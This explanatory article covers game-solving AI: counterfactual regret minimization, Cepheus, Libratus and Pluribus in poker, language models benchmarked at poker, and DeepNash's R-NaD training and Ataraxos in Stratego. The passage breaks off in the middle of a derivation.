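AI systems now search for such variants. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to repeatedly rewrite the code of CFR's update rules, and kept the versions with the lowest exploitability on four small games. Across 18 games, including those four, the best version ranked first on 15 and in the top three on the rest. Its most important feature was that it left the first 500 of 1,000 iterations out of the average.

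### Solving limit hold'em

In 1997 the computer scientists Koller and Pfeffer wrote that full-scale poker would probably never be solved. The largest poker game solved before CFR, Rhode Island hold'em, had 3.94 million information sets. In 2015 Bowling and colleagues announced that they had essentially solved heads-up limit hold'em, which has 3.19 × 10^14 information sets. Treating hands that differ only by a swap of suits as identical reduces this to 1.38 × 10^13, still hundreds of times more than any game solved before.

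Storing a regret and an average probability for each action would have taken 262 terabytes. CFR+ also reduced the storage needed, because it leaves many regrets at zero and zeros compress well. The compressed regrets took up less than 11 terabytes. The team split the game into 110,565 parts and spread them over 200 computers with 24 processor cores each. Each computer kept its compressed share on disk, loaded one part at a time, updated it and saved it again.

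Unlike Monte Carlo CFR, this program went through the whole game in every iteration, which took about an hour. It ran for 1,579 iterations over 68.5 days, the equivalent of 900 years on a single core. This produced Cepheus, which has an exploitability of 0.986 mbb/game.

Cepheus uses the current strategy from CFR+ rather than the average. In practice, the current strategies in CFR+ tend to converge without averaging, although nobody had proved that they must. Bowling and colleagues also computed the average, found it more exploitable, and discarded it.

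Some of Cepheus's strategy agrees with what professionals already believed. As dealer, it almost never opens by just calling (0.06% of the time). But as the non-dealer, it plays more hands than most people do and is much more willing to re-raise with a low pair. Some strong players like to make the last allowed raise in the first betting round when they are the dealer. Cepheus does so less than 0.01% of the time with a pair of aces, and is most likely to do so with a pair of twos.

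### Why a table cannot hold Stratego

All these variants are tabular, meaning they store separate numbers for each action at each information set. Sampling reduces the work in each iteration, but the table stays the same size. For limit hold'em, the table takes 262 terabytes, or about 19 bytes per information set. Full-size no-limit hold'em is far too big for such a table, so poker programs apply CFR to a simplified game in which similar bets and similar hands share an entry.

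In Stratego, a table for the first move alone would be too large to store. A player can arrange the pieces in about 1.4 × 10^33 ways, and each arrangement is a separate information set before anyone has moved. At 19 bytes each, the table would be about 10^20 times the size of the one for limit hold'em. Every later move multiplies the number of entries, since the player must also take into account what both sides have done and revealed. Perolat and colleagues add that Stratego, unlike poker, doesn't break down easily into smaller problems that a program could solve one at a time.

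A neural network can replace the table by estimating the numbers it would have held from a description of the situation. This lets the network respond to positions it has never seen. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* that most neural versions of CFR imitate the basic algorithm and are hard to combine with faster variants. DeepNash and Ataraxos also use neural networks, but they train them with other learning rules.

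## How did Libratus and Pluribus beat professional poker players?

Heads-up no-limit hold'em is too large for CFR to solve directly, so Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University split the problem up. Their program Libratus computed a rough strategy for the whole game in advance. During each hand, it computed a more detailed strategy for the part of the game the hand had reached, and overnight it filled gaps that its opponents had found. In January 2017, it beat four professionals who specialized in the heads-up game. Two years later, their program Pluribus, which used far less computing power, beat professionals at six-player tables.

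### Libratus's blueprint

Libratus began with an abstraction, a smaller version of the game that keeps most of its strategy. The abstraction allowed only certain bet sizes, mostly simple fractions or multiples of the pot. Each hand had its own strategy in the first two betting rounds, but in the last two, similar hands were grouped and every hand in a group shared the same strategy. In the third round, an algorithm sorted 55 million possible hands into 2.5 million groups, and in the fourth it sorted 2.4 billion into 1.25 million, or about 1,900 hands per group.

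Libratus then computed its blueprint strategy by playing this smaller game against itself using Monte Carlo CFR. In the second half of the run, it usually skipped actions with very negative regret, which made the computation about three times faster.

The blueprint alone was no better than earlier programs. In tests that Brown and Sandholm ran before the match, it lost to Baby Tartanian8, their champion program from 2016, by 8 mbb/game, with a margin of error of 15. When Libratus also computed finer strategies during play, it beat Baby Tartanian8 by 63 mbb/game, with a margin of error of 28.

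### Solving the rest of the hand during play

Libratus normally followed the blueprint for the first two betting rounds. From the third round on, it used subgame solving, which means computing a new strategy for the remaining play. Unlike the blueprint, the new strategy treated every hand separately. At this stage, Libratus used the blueprint only to estimate how much each hand was worth.

A chess program also calculates from the current position, and it can ignore positions that the game never reached. In poker, ignoring them can produce a strategy that the opponent can exploit, as the one-bet game from earlier shows. Suppose player 2 faces a bet and solves only the rest of the game. She assumes that player 1 bluffs at the equilibrium rate, so calling and folding both lose her 1 chip on average, and "always fold" counts as a correct solution. But it is correct only if he doesn't respond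 to it. If she always folds, he can bet with every losing card and raise his average winnings from 0.5 chips a hand to 1.

Brown and Sandholm call this unsafe subgame solving. In the safe version, Libratus builds an augmented subgame in which the opponent receives a random hand, then either plays out the subgame or takes an alternative payoff. That payoff is the blueprint's estimate of what the hand is worth to the opponent at this point. If Libratus's new strategy is too weak against some hand, the opponent will enter the subgame with that hand and profit. Solving the augmented subgame therefore pushes Libratus toward a strategy that makes no hand worth more to the opponent than the blueprint estimated.

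In the one-bet game, this is enough to determine player 2's calling rate. Player 1's alternative payoffs are the equilibrium values of a bet, which are 2 chips with a winning card and −1 with a losing card. If player 2 calls with probability c, player 1 earns 1 + 2c by entering the subgame with a winning card and 1 − 4c with a losing one. The first is at most 2 only if c is at most 1/2, and the second is at most −1 only if c is at least 1/2, so player 2 must call exactly half the time.

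In real poker, the alternative payoffs are only estimates. Brown and Sandholm proved that if each estimate is off by at most Δ, the new strategy's exploitability is at most 2Δ higher than that of the best strategy that changes play only in those subgames. Earlier safe methods used upper limits instead of estimates, which made them too cautious, and they lost to unsafe methods in direct matches. Libratus also guarded less against hands that an opponent could hold only after a blunder. For example, a player should fold a seven and a two of different suits immediately, so a new strategy does little harm if it makes that hand slightly more valuable later.

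Brown and Sandholm measured the benefit in simplified forms of hold'em small enough that they could calculate exploitability exactly. The table gives the results in mbb/game.

| Method | Small two-round game | Large two-round game | Three-round game |
|---|---|---|---|
| No subgame solving | 91.3 | 41.3 | 346 |
| Unsafe subgame solving | 5.5 | 397 | 79.3 |
| Safe subgame solving | 22.6 | 9.8 | 72.6 |

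Unsafe solving gave the best result in one game, but in another it made the strategy almost ten times as exploitable as it was without any solving. Libratus used unsafe solving once per hand, when it first reached the third round, and safe solving after that.

Subgame solving also helped with unexpected bets. If the abstraction included bets of $100 and $200 and the opponent bet $150, older programs rounded the bet to one of those sizes. Libratus added the actual bet to the subgame and solved it again, and did the same for each later unexpected bet. The alternative payoff was what the opponent could have earned with the best bet size already in the abstraction, so he gained nothing by choosing a size outside it. In a small test game, this lowered exploitability from 1,465 to 119 mbb/game. Researchers at the University of Alberta independently developed a similar method for their program DeepStack,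 which beat professionals who weren't heads-up specialists.

Libratus also made its own bets harder to prepare for by raising or lowering all its bet sizes by a random percentage of up to 8% in each hand that reached subgame solving.

### Repairs overnight

In the first two rounds, Libratus still rounded most unexpected bets, so the professionals could search for sizes that it handled badly. The third part of the program, the self-improver, used their bets to choose which weaknesses to fix. Each night it picked three first-round bet sizes that the players had used often and that were far from any in the blueprint. It computed a strategy for responding to each one and added to the blueprint those that were accurate enough by morning.

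In *Carnegie Mellon Reveals Inner Workings of Victorious AI* (Spice, 2017), Sandholm explained that game programs that learn from opponents usually look for mistakes to exploit, which makes the programs exploitable too. Libratus instead used the professionals' bets mainly to decide which calculations to do next. It computed its responses using game theory, and most were meant to work against any opponent. It prepared some by assuming that the opponent always bet a particular size, and used these only against players who did so most of the time.

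### The 2017 match

Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou played 120,000 hands against Libratus over 20 days at a Pittsburgh casino. They shared $200,000 in prize money. Each player was guaranteed $20,000, and the rest of his share depended on how far he finished ahead of the worst of the four.

Libratus won by 147 mbb/game, nearly three times the rate professionals aim for against a weaker opponent, and finished ahead of each player individually. With a big blind of $100, its total winnings were about $1.76 million in chips.

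Brown and Sandholm report a p-value of 0.0002, so a result this extreme would be very unlikely if the two sides were equally good. The p-value implies a standard error of about 40 mbb/game, which puts the true margin probably between 70 and 225 mbb/game. The calculation treats the hands as independent, which isn't quite right because both sides adapted during the match. Even so, the result is too large to plausibly be luck.

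### Searching ahead with six players

Libratus always solved subgames to the end of the hand. That takes too much computation with six players, because each extra player multiplies the number of ways a hand can continue. Pluribus therefore had to stop its search partway and estimate what would happen next.

Chess programs give each final position in the search a fixed value. Brown and Sandholm use rock-paper-scissors to show why this fails when information is hidden. Suppose player 1 picks first, in secret, and searches one move ahead. If she assumes that player 2 will throw each shape a third of the time, then rock, paper and scissors are all worth zero to her. Always throwing rock therefore looks as good as any other strategy, but player 2 can beat it by always throwing paper.

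Pluribus instead assumes that when the search stops, each remaining player, including itself, can choose among four strategies for the rest of the hand. One is the blueprint, and the others are three versions of it: one that folds more often, one that calls more often and one that raises more often. To make the version that folds more, Pluribus multiplies every folding probability by five and rescales the probabilities to add up to one. A player who would fold 20% of the time, call 50% and raise 30% then folds about 56% of the time.

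Players choose among these strategies without seeing one another's choices, and they can mix them. If Pluribus evaluates an unbalanced plan, such as betting only strong hands, its opponents can switch to the strategy that does best against that plan, so the plan scores poorly. Brown and Sandholm (2019) estimate in *Supplementary Materials for Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that limiting search depth reduced the computing power and memory needed by a factor of at least 100,000.

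Pluribus searches to the end of the hand in the last two betting rounds, and also in the second round if only two players reach it. If more than two players reach the second round, its search in that round stops at the start of the third round or the second raise, whichever comes first.

### Planning for every hand

Before it acts, Pluribus works out what it would do with every hand it could be holding, then plays the action for the hand it has. This keeps its bets from giving away its cards.

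Pluribus tracks the probability that each player holds each of the 1,326 possible private hands, based only on the public cards and the betting. It updates these probabilities after each betting round. In the one-bet game, for example, the probability that player 1 has a winning card rises from one-half to two-thirds once he bets. Pluribus also does this for its own hand, which lets it bluff in the right proportion to its strong hands.

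To make these updates, Pluribus assumes that its opponents follow the strategy it has calculated for their seats. This makes its search unsafe, like the method Libratus used only once per hand. Brown and Sandholm chose unsafe search because, when done carefully, it usually does better in matches and was about four times as fast. To reduce the risk, Pluribus starts each search from the beginning of the current betting round, so the calculation allows for opponents who have already departed from the expected strategy in that round.

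Safe search would not have guaranteed success with six players, because even an equilibrium strategy can lose against several opponents. Pluribus plays a fixed strategy and doesn't adjust to its opponents' habits.

Pluribus's blueprint took eight days to compute on one 64-core server, using 12,400 core hours that would have cost about $144 at the cloud prices of the time. Libratus needed around 15 million core hours, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker* (2019). During play, Pluribus ran on two ordinary server processors and took about 20 seconds per hand when playing copies of itself, roughly twice as fast as professionals.

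### The two Pluribus experiments

In the first experiment, one copy of Pluribus played against five professionals at a time. Thirteen professionals took part, each of whom had won more than $1 million at poker, and they played 10,000 hands over 12 days. Each kept the same alias throughout, so the players could learn one another's habits. They divided $50,000, and each earned between $0.40 and $1.60 per hand depending on results. Pluribus won an average of 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand (48 mbb/game), with a standard error of 25 mbb/game and a p-value of 0.028.

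In the second experiment, one professional at a time played against five copies of Pluribus. The copies couldn't collude, because none of them had information about who its opponents were. Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands for $2,000, with another $2,000 for whichever of them did better. Pluribus won an average of 32 mbb/game (standard error 15, p = 0.014). It beat Elias by 40 mbb/game (standard error 22) and Ferguson by 25 (standard error 20), though the result against Ferguson is not statistically significant on its own.

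### How AIVAT reduces luck

Both win rates rely on AIVAT, a scoring method that removes some of the luck from poker results. It works because researchers know the probability of every card and can look up how often Pluribus would have taken each action.

Suppose Pluribus bets half the time in some situation and checks the other half. It estimates that betting earns 3 big blinds on average and checking earns 1, so the situation is worth 2 before it acts. If it happens to bet and wins 5 big blinds, AIVAT subtracts the 3 that betting was expected to earn and adds the 2 that the situation was worth, for an adjusted score of 4.

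This correction doesn't favor Pluribus, even if its estimates are wrong. The amount subtracted depends on which action Pluribus took, but over many hands it averages out to the amount added back. Bad estimates only make the correction remove less luck. AIVAT makes the same correction for the cards dealt, and it also considers how Pluribus would have done with other hands it could have held. It can't correct for luck in the humans' choices, because nobody knows the probabilities behind them.

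AIVAT reduces the variance by a factor of about nine, so 10,000 hands with it are about as informative as 90,000 without it. Without AIVAT, the standard error in the first experiment would have been about 75 mbb/game instead of 25, which is too large to distinguish a win rate of 48 from zero.

### How strong is the evidence?

The evidence is weaker for Pluribus than for Libratus. In the first experiment, the 95% confidence interval for Pluribus's win rate runs from about −1 to 97 mbb/game. Brown and Sandholm used a one-tailed test, which checks only whether Pluribus was better than the humans. A two-tailed test, which checks for a difference in either direction, gives a p-value of about 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The players played 13 more hands than planned, and including them would have raised the average win rate from 47.7 to 50.9 mbb/game.

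The second experiment strengthens the case considerably. Fisher's method, a standard formula, combines the two p-values into one of about 0.0035. Pluribus was therefore likely better than these professionals, but the experiments don't show by how much. The results are also too uncertain to rank the professionals. The one who played the most hands against Pluribus won 142 mbb/game at those tables, but with a standard error of 86.

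The conditions may have slightly favored Pluribus. The organizers asked the professionals in the first experiment to play four tables at once, though the players had no time limit and later asked if they could play up to six. The organizers paid them an average of about $1 per hand, which is little for people who had won millions.

Pluribus's opponents also had only 12 days to find its weaknesses. Brown and Sandholm point out that AI systems for the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II beat top players at first, but that people learned to beat them with more practice. Pluribus's results stayed fairly steady over the 12 days, which suggests that the professionals hadn't found a weakness. Libratus won a longer match against specialists who were looking for bets it handled badly.

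### What self-play taught the programs

Pluribus's strategy matched that of professionals on limping, which means calling the big blind at the start of a hand instead of folding or raising. Players generally consider this a mistake for everyone except the small blind, who has already paid half the amount needed to call. Pluribus limped early in its self-play and gradually stopped.

Pluribus made donk bets far more often than the professionals did. A player makes a donk bet by calling at the end of one betting round and then betting first in the next. Most professionals avoid this because it seems to make little strategic sense.

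Both programs also bet unusual amounts. Michael Gagliano, one of the 13 professionals, told Carnegie Mellon University that Pluribus made several plays that people don't make, especially in its bet sizes. Libratus often made overbets, which are bets larger than the pot, according to an account quoted in *AI Finds A Way* (2026).

Overbets allow more bluffing. One in three pot-sized bets can be a bluff, as in the one-bet game, but two in five can be when the bet is twice the pot. However, a larger bluff loses more when the opponent calls.

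Elias thought Pluribus's main strength was its use of mixed strategies. Professionals try to randomize too, he said, but most people can't do it consistently.

### Poker programs in 2026

Commercial poker programs now combine the same ideas with neural networks. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) describes GTO Wizard AI, which their company built to help players study the game. It trained on hundreds of millions of hands of self-play and computes its strategy during play, so it doesn't depend on a fixed list of bet sizes. In 2022 it beat Slumbot, the winner of the last Annual Computer Poker Competition, by 194 mbb/game over 150,000 hands. Provost and colleagues call it superhuman, though they base this on its results against other programs rather than a match with professionals.

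They also used it to test general language models at heads-up no-limit hold'em. Each model played 5,000 hands without poker software, and AIVAT adjusted the scores. The best, GPT-5.3, lost 160 mbb/game. GPT-4, which came out less than three years earlier, lost 1,362, about twice as much as a player who always folds.

*PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) cut these losses by about half or more by giving the language model written advice. Experienced players on the team wrote the advice, partly based on what they had learned from equilibrium programs. At each decision, ordinary code selects the relevant advice and rules out poor actions, and the language model chooses from the remaining actions. The table combines results from both papers.

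| Player | Result against GTO Wizard AI (mbb/game) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with expert advice | −57 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with expert advice | −80 |
| GPT-5.5 | −132 |
| GPT-5.3 | −160 |
| Slumbot | −194 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −204 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −308 |
| Always folds | −646 |
| GPT-4 | −1,362 |

Even without advice, GPT-5.5 lost less than Slumbot, a program designed only for poker. That doesn't prove it would beat Slumbot, because poker results don't always carry over from one opponent to another. For example, *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians* (2026) describes a self-play program that can bet any amount. Late in training, the program's results against Slumbot stopped improving much, but it kept getting better at beating its own earlier versions.

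The language models made both basic and strategic mistakes. GPT-5.3 misread about 2% of its hands, usually by confusing two cards of the same suit with two of different suits. When an opponent opened with a raise, GPT-5.3 raised again only with its very best hands, so an observant opponent would know what it had. Provost and colleagues found that the models seemed to choose the best action for the hand they held, without considering what they would do with other hands. Pluribus avoids this problem by planning for every hand it could hold.

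A match against GTO Wizard AI doesn't fully reveal this weakness, because the program doesn't adjust to its opponents. In the one-bet game, a player who never bluffs still averages 0.5 chips against an opponent who calls half the time, the same as he would earn by bluffing correctly. He earns less only when the opponent notices and folds more often. An opponent who studied the language models could probably win more from them than GTO Wizard AI did.

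Language models vary widely in poker skill. In *Game Arena* (2026), each model played about 180,000 hands against the others. GPT-5.2 finished ahead of all nine opponents, winning about 466 mbb/game, while GPT-5 mini lost about 949 mbb/game.

*Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (2026) tried to teach language models to randomize properly by turning an equilibrium program's decisions into readable explanations. The distance between the models' action probabilities and the program's fell from 0.211 to 0.100, where zero is a perfect match.

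In smaller games, the best language models already play close to perfectly. In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) generated 50 new betting games, so that models couldn't rely on remembered solutions, and calculated exact equilibria for 27 of them. Five leading models broke even on average against equilibrium play. The strongest, GPT-6 Astra, chose a best possible action against the equilibrium in 99.1% of its decisions.

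The models still didn't randomize the way an equilibrium strategy does, and the strongest gave almost the same answer every time. This may not matter much in games this small. Shadarevian and colleagues estimate that an opponent who exploited it would gain only about 0.06 chips per deal from the best models, assuming the models played the rest of their moves at equilibrium.

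## How did DeepNash learn Stratego, and how strong was it?

In 2022 Google's AI lab DeepMind announced DeepNash, a Stratego program that reached the level of human experts. Earlier programs had struggled to get past amateurs. DeepNash chose each move directly with a neural network and used no search. It learned through self-play, using a method called Regularized Nash Dynamics (R-NaD) rather than CFR. R-NaD alters the rewards during training so that play settles down instead of cycling.

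### Why poker's methods did not fit

Libratus and Pluribus both worked through every hand a player might hold, which is manageable with 1,326 hands. A Stratego player has about 1.4 × 10^33 possible starting arrangements, and a computer checking a trillion per second would need more than 40 trillion years to check them all. Battles rule out some arrangements by revealing pieces, but few battles happen early in the game.

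The length of the game is a separate problem. A hand of poker ends after at most four betting rounds, so Libratus could calculate to the end of it, but Stratego games often last hundreds of moves. Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mastering Stratego, the classic game of imperfect information* that length also makes learning harder, because it is rarely obvious how much any one move contributed to the result.

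DeepMind's DeepNash doesn't estimate the identities of its opponent's hidden pieces or simulate future moves, so all its skill had to come from training.

### Why plain self-play goes in circles

Perolat and colleagues illustrate R-NaD with matching pennies, a game in which each player secretly picks heads or tails. Player 1 wins a point from player 2 if the picks match and loses a point if they differ. The table gives player 1's payoffs.

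| | Player 2 picks heads | Player 2 picks tails |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 picks heads | 1 | −1 |
| Player 1 picks tails | −1 | 1 |

At the only equilibrium, both players pick heads half the time. To see why self-play misses it, suppose that both players learn by replicator dynamics, a standard model in which an action's probability grows in proportion to how much better than average the action is doing:

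dπ(a)/dt = π(a) · (Q(a) − V)

Here π(a) is the probability of action a, Q(a) is its average payoff against the opponent's current strategy, and V is the player's average payoff over all actions. If player 1 picks heads with probability p and player 2 with probability q, this becomes:

- dp/dt = 2p(1 − p)(2q − 1)
- dq/dt = −2q(1 − q)(2p − 1)

Suppose both players start by picking heads 80% of the time. Player 1 is winning and shifts further toward heads, reaching 88%. Player 2 shifts toward tails, and once player 2 picks tails more than half the time, player 1 starts to follow. Player 2 then shifts back toward heads, and the cycle repeats forever, with each player's probability of heads swinging between about 12% and 88%.

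They can't spiral in toward the equilibrium because these equations never change the product p(1 − p)q(1 − q), which is 0.0256 at the start and would have to be 0.0625 at the equilibrium. More generally, Perolat, Munos and colleagues (2020) proved in *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* that in any two-player zero-sum game whose equilibrium uses every action, strategies that follow any of a broad family of learning rules, including replicator dynamics, keep returning close to where they started.

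CFR handles cycling by averaging its strategies over the whole run. That is easy with a table of probabilities but hard with a neural network, because averaging the weights of two networks doesn't generally average their strategies. R-NaD instead makes the current strategy converge.

### The three steps of R-NaD

R-NaD starts with a reference strategy μ for each player, which can be arbitrary, and repeats three steps.

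1. **Transform the reward.** When player 1 picks a and player 2 picks b, player 1 receives r(a, b) − η · log(π₁(a)/μ₁(a)) + η · log(π₂(b)/μ₂(b)), where r(a, b) is the normal payoff, π₁ and π₂ are the current strategies, and η sets the size of the penalty. Player 2 receives the negative of this amount.
2. **Let play settle.** Both players learn by replicator dynamics in the transformed game until their strategies stop changing. The result is the fixed point.
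3. **Move the reference.** The fixed point becomes the new μ, and the process returns to step 1.

The first logarithm penalizes player 1 for choosing an action more often than the reference does. Say the reference picks tails 20% of the time and η is 0.5. If player 1 moves to 40% tails, each tails loses an extra 0.5 · log 2, or about 0.35 points. Each heads gains about 0.14 points, because heads is now rarer than in the reference, but any departure from the reference brings a penalty on average. The second logarithm adds player 2's penalty to player 1's reward, which keeps the game zero-sum.

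The penalty works like friction on a pendulum. In the 2020 paper, Perolat and colleagues proved that replicator dynamics with this penalty converges to a single fixed point. In a game like matching pennies, the distance to that point (measured by the KL divergence, a standard comparison of probability distributions) shrinks at least as fast as e^(−ηt). A larger η makes play settle sooner but moves the fixed point further from the equilibrium of the real game.

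With η at 0.5 and a reference of 80% heads for both players, player 1 settles on picking heads 70.6% of the time and player 2 on 43.6%. This isn't an equilibrium of matching pennies, because player 2 favors tails and so tails earns player 1 about 0.26 more than heads. But the penalty on tails is also about 0.26 higher than on heads, so player 1 has no reason to change strategy.

Step 3 removes this distortion by making the fixed point the new reference. Staying there then carries no penalty, and player 1 can drift further toward tails. The table shows the same example over six rounds.

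| Round | Player 1 picks heads | Player 2 picks heads |
|---|---|---|
| Starting reference | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 1 | 70.6% | 43.6% |
| 2 | 51.8% | 40.0% |
| 3 | 46.3% | 47.2% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 50.9% |
| 5 | 50.0% | 50.9% |
| 6 | 50.4% | 50.2% |

The strategies still circle the equilibrium, but each round roughly halves their distance from it. The process can stop only when the fixed point and the reference are the same. The penalties are then zero, so neither player can gain by changing strategy in the original game either.

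The proof that these rounds reach an equilibrium covers only games in which every equilibrium uses every action at least occasionally. Perolat and colleagues conjectured that the result holds more widely but couldn't prove it. The proof doesn't cover Stratego or Kuhn poker, because both games have legal moves that good players never make. In Stratego, they never attack a known Bomb with the Marshal when a Miner could do it safely, and in Kuhn poker, they never fold a king.

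In Leduc poker, one of the small games they tested, they added up how much each player could gain by switching to a best response. A neural network trained with a gradually shrinking penalty reduced this total to 0.10, compared with 0.12 for the best earlier method of the same kind. When the final penalty was too small, training sometimes diverged. Moving the reference instead let them keep the penalty large, which made the method less sensitive to the choice of η.

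### From matching pennies to Stratego

Nobody can run these equations exactly for Stratego, so DeepNash approximates them with a neural network. The network takes what a player can see and produces a probability for each possible action and an estimate of the player's chance of winning. It also chooses the starting arrangement. During training the network played both sides, and the penalties for straying from the reference were added to the result of each game.

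The update rule, called neural replicator dynamics, helps the network resume bluffing when bluffing becomes worthwhile again. An ordinary policy-gradient method, the usual way to train such a network, scales each adjustment by the action's current probability, so an action the network has almost abandoned recovers very slowly, even after it becomes useful again. Actions constantly regain their value in self-play. For example, if a network stops bluffing, its copies learn to give way to every threatening piece, which makes bluffing effective again. Neural replicator dynamics drops the extra scaling, so the network's probabilities approximately follow the replicator equation.

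According to Sokota and colleagues, DeepNash needed about 5.5 billion games of self-play, far more than their own program, Ataraxos, later used. DeepNash's developers also added a few corrections that applied during play.

The trained network varies its starting arrangements enough that an opponent can't learn them over a series of games, and it randomizes between moves that seem about equally good.

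### Bluffs in recorded games

Perolat and colleagues, who are cautious about the word "deception", describe several bluffs from DeepNash's games against people.

In one game, the human player's 8 (a Colonel) was already revealed, and DeepNash had lost its only 9. Its 10, the Marshal, was the only piece it had left that could chase and beat an 8. DeepNash chased the 8 with a Scout instead. A Scout is a 2, one of the weakest pieces, but the opponent couldn't tell it was a Scout as long as it moved one square at a time.

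If the pursuer really was the 10, the human opponent would have lost the 8 by attacking it. The opponent instead retreated and led the pursuer toward the Spy, which can capture a 10 by attacking first. The Spy attacked, but the pursuer was a Scout, and the Spy lost. DeepNash had risked one of its eight Scouts and removed the only piece that could take its 10 without also being lost.

This fits the definition of a bluff. A real 10 would also have chased the 8, and the Scout gained because the opponent treated it as a 10.

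DeepNash also profited from the opposite mistake, when an opponent took its unrevealed 10 for a weaker piece. The two kinds of bluff support each other. In the one-bet poker game, player 1's bluffs make money because they lead the opponent to call when player 1 holds the winning cards. Similarly, a player who sometimes chases with Scouts gives opponents a reason to challenge the piece that turns out to be the 10.

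In another game, DeepNash moved an unrevealed Scout close to the opponent's 10, where it could pass for the Spy. This threat helped DeepNash capture a 5 with its 7 a few moves later. The capture won material and kept the 5 from taking the Scout, which would have exposed the bluff.

At other times DeepNash passed up material to keep its pieces hidden. In one position it could have captured a 6 with its 9, but it assigned that move almost no probability. Perolat and colleagues suggest that keeping the 9 hidden was probably worth more than the 6. A capture reveals both pieces, and the enemy 10 can hunt down a 9 much more easily once its position is known. This is an interpretation, since the network outputs probabilities, not reasons.

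The network's estimates of its winning chances are some evidence that it had learned the value of information. In a game that Perolat and colleagues describe, DeepNash lost a 7 and an 8 early on, while its opponent kept every piece ranked 7 or higher. In exchange, DeepNash found out where the opponent's 10, 9, two 7s and one of the 8s were. It was well behind on pieces, but the network put its chance of winning at 70%, and it won.

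The developers picked these examples, so they don't show how often DeepNash bluffed or how often its bluffs failed. But the examples do show that self-play produced bluffs that worked on experienced human players.

### The results of 2022

DeepMind first tested DeepNash against existing Stratego programs, including several winners of the Computer Stratego World Championship. It won at least 97% of its games against each of them. These programs were too weak for the results to show much about how DeepNash compares with strong humans. Ataraxos, a much better player, later won 97 to 99 games out of 100 against each of five such programs. Sokota and colleagues consider these opponents useful only as a basic check that a program works.

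The more important test took place in April 2022 on Gravon, an online Stratego platform. DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games (84%) against human players. This put it third in the site's ranking for 2022 and among the top three of all time.

Vincent de Boer, a former world champion who worked on the project, said he had never heard of a program that came close to beating an experienced player in a match. He expected DeepNash to do very well if it could enter the human world championship.

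### How good were its opponents?

Sokota and colleagues argue that the Gravon result overstates DeepNash's strength. By 2022 most players had left the site, and its final ranking for that year lists only 25 people. They judge that DeepNash's opponents were far below the best humans. The all-time ranking has the same problem because, although it includes players from busier years, DeepNash earned its rating against people still playing in April 2022.

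The opponents also didn't know they were part of an evaluation, so they may not have played their hardest. They didn't know they were facing a program, so they had no reason to look for the kinds of mistakes programs make. And because they didn't know its strategy was fixed, they couldn't count on a trick that had worked once to work again.

Fifty games against people who thought they were playing another person can show that DeepNash plays well, but they are a poor test of whether anyone can exploit it. The poker professionals who played Libratus had a better chance to find weaknesses. They knew they were playing a program, had money at stake, and spent 20 days searching for bet sizes it handled badly, though Libratus repaired some of these weaknesses overnight.

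DeepNash faced stronger opposition at the 2023 Stratego World Championship, where DeepMind demonstrated it against attendees. It won 19 games and lost 9. Sokota and colleagues report that it lost to most of the highest-ranked players who played it, including Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion.

Neither sample is large. Assuming the games are independent, the 95% confidence interval for DeepNash's win rate is about 72% to 92% on Gravon and about 49% to 82% at the championship, so the drop from 84% to 68% could be chance. Who beat it is more informative than the overall score, though a few games against each top player are weak evidence when luck plays such a large part.

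The results also don't show how close DeepNash came to a Nash equilibrium. DeepMind's announcement describes its play as converging to one and therefore very hard to exploit. But Stratego is too large to measure DeepNash's exploitability, and the convergence proof doesn't cover the game. An equilibrium player would at least break even on average against anyone, so DeepNash's losses to most of the top players are weak evidence that it fell short.

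A match against Ataraxos would have shown more clearly how strong DeepNash was. Sokota and colleagues proposed one and offered to build any software needed for it, but DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer worked.

DeepNash is still best described as playing at the level of a human expert, as Perolat and colleagues claimed in 2022. It beat most of the experienced players it met, both online and at a world championship. No result shows that it was better than the best humans, and the few games it played against them suggest that it was not.

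## How did Ataraxos become the first superhuman Stratego player?

In 2025 Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, a four-time Stratego world champion, with 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws. *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) announced the result that November, and *Nature* published a later version on September 30, 2026 (Zewe, 2026, *This game-playing AI is the new champ at Stratego*). Ataraxos learned entirely from self-play, as DeepNash did, but unlike DeepNash it also searches during a game, and it cost far less to train.

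### Two networks that learn from the same games

Stratego has two phases, and Ataraxos has a neural network for each. The setup network places the 40 pieces one at a time, with each choice depending on the pieces already placed. The move network then gives a probability for every legal move and estimates the chances of a win, a loss and a draw. Both are transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, but they are far smaller, with 12.6 million and 14.7 million parameters.

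The two networks train together. The setup network supplies the starting positions for self-play and learns from the results which arrangements win. When Sokota and colleagues used random arrangements instead, the program improved much less. Random arrangements are weak, and they also gave the move network misleading examples of where opponents keep their pieces.

The move network takes in the board, the last 32 moves and a summary of how each piece has behaved, including whether it has threatened an enemy, fled from one, protected another piece or passed up an attack. Human players use the same clues to guess what a piece is. In self-play the opponent is a copy of the network that receives these clues too, so a piece that always behaves according to its rank reveals that rank. This gives the network an incentive to learn to bluff.

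After each batch of about 5 million moves, the training algorithm estimates how much better or worse each move turned out than the network predicted. It then adjusts the network's move probabilities, using only the quarter of moves with the largest differences. Leaving out the rest made each round of training about 2.5 times faster. It also made the program learn more from each game and end up stronger, which Sokota and colleagues can't fully explain.

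### Large updates early, small updates late

As in DeepNash, training penalizes Ataraxos's move network for straying from a reference strategy, but Ataraxos's reference stays fixed. It picks a random piece and then a random legal move for that piece. The penalty and the size of the updates both shrink during training, and the main idea is to keep them in proportion.

Matching pennies shows why this works. Suppose the reference is to pick heads half the time, the penalty has strength α, and each update has size η. Let x and y be the two players' log-odds of picking heads, log(p/(1 − p)), which are both zero at the equilibrium. Close to the equilibrium, one round of updates changes them to:

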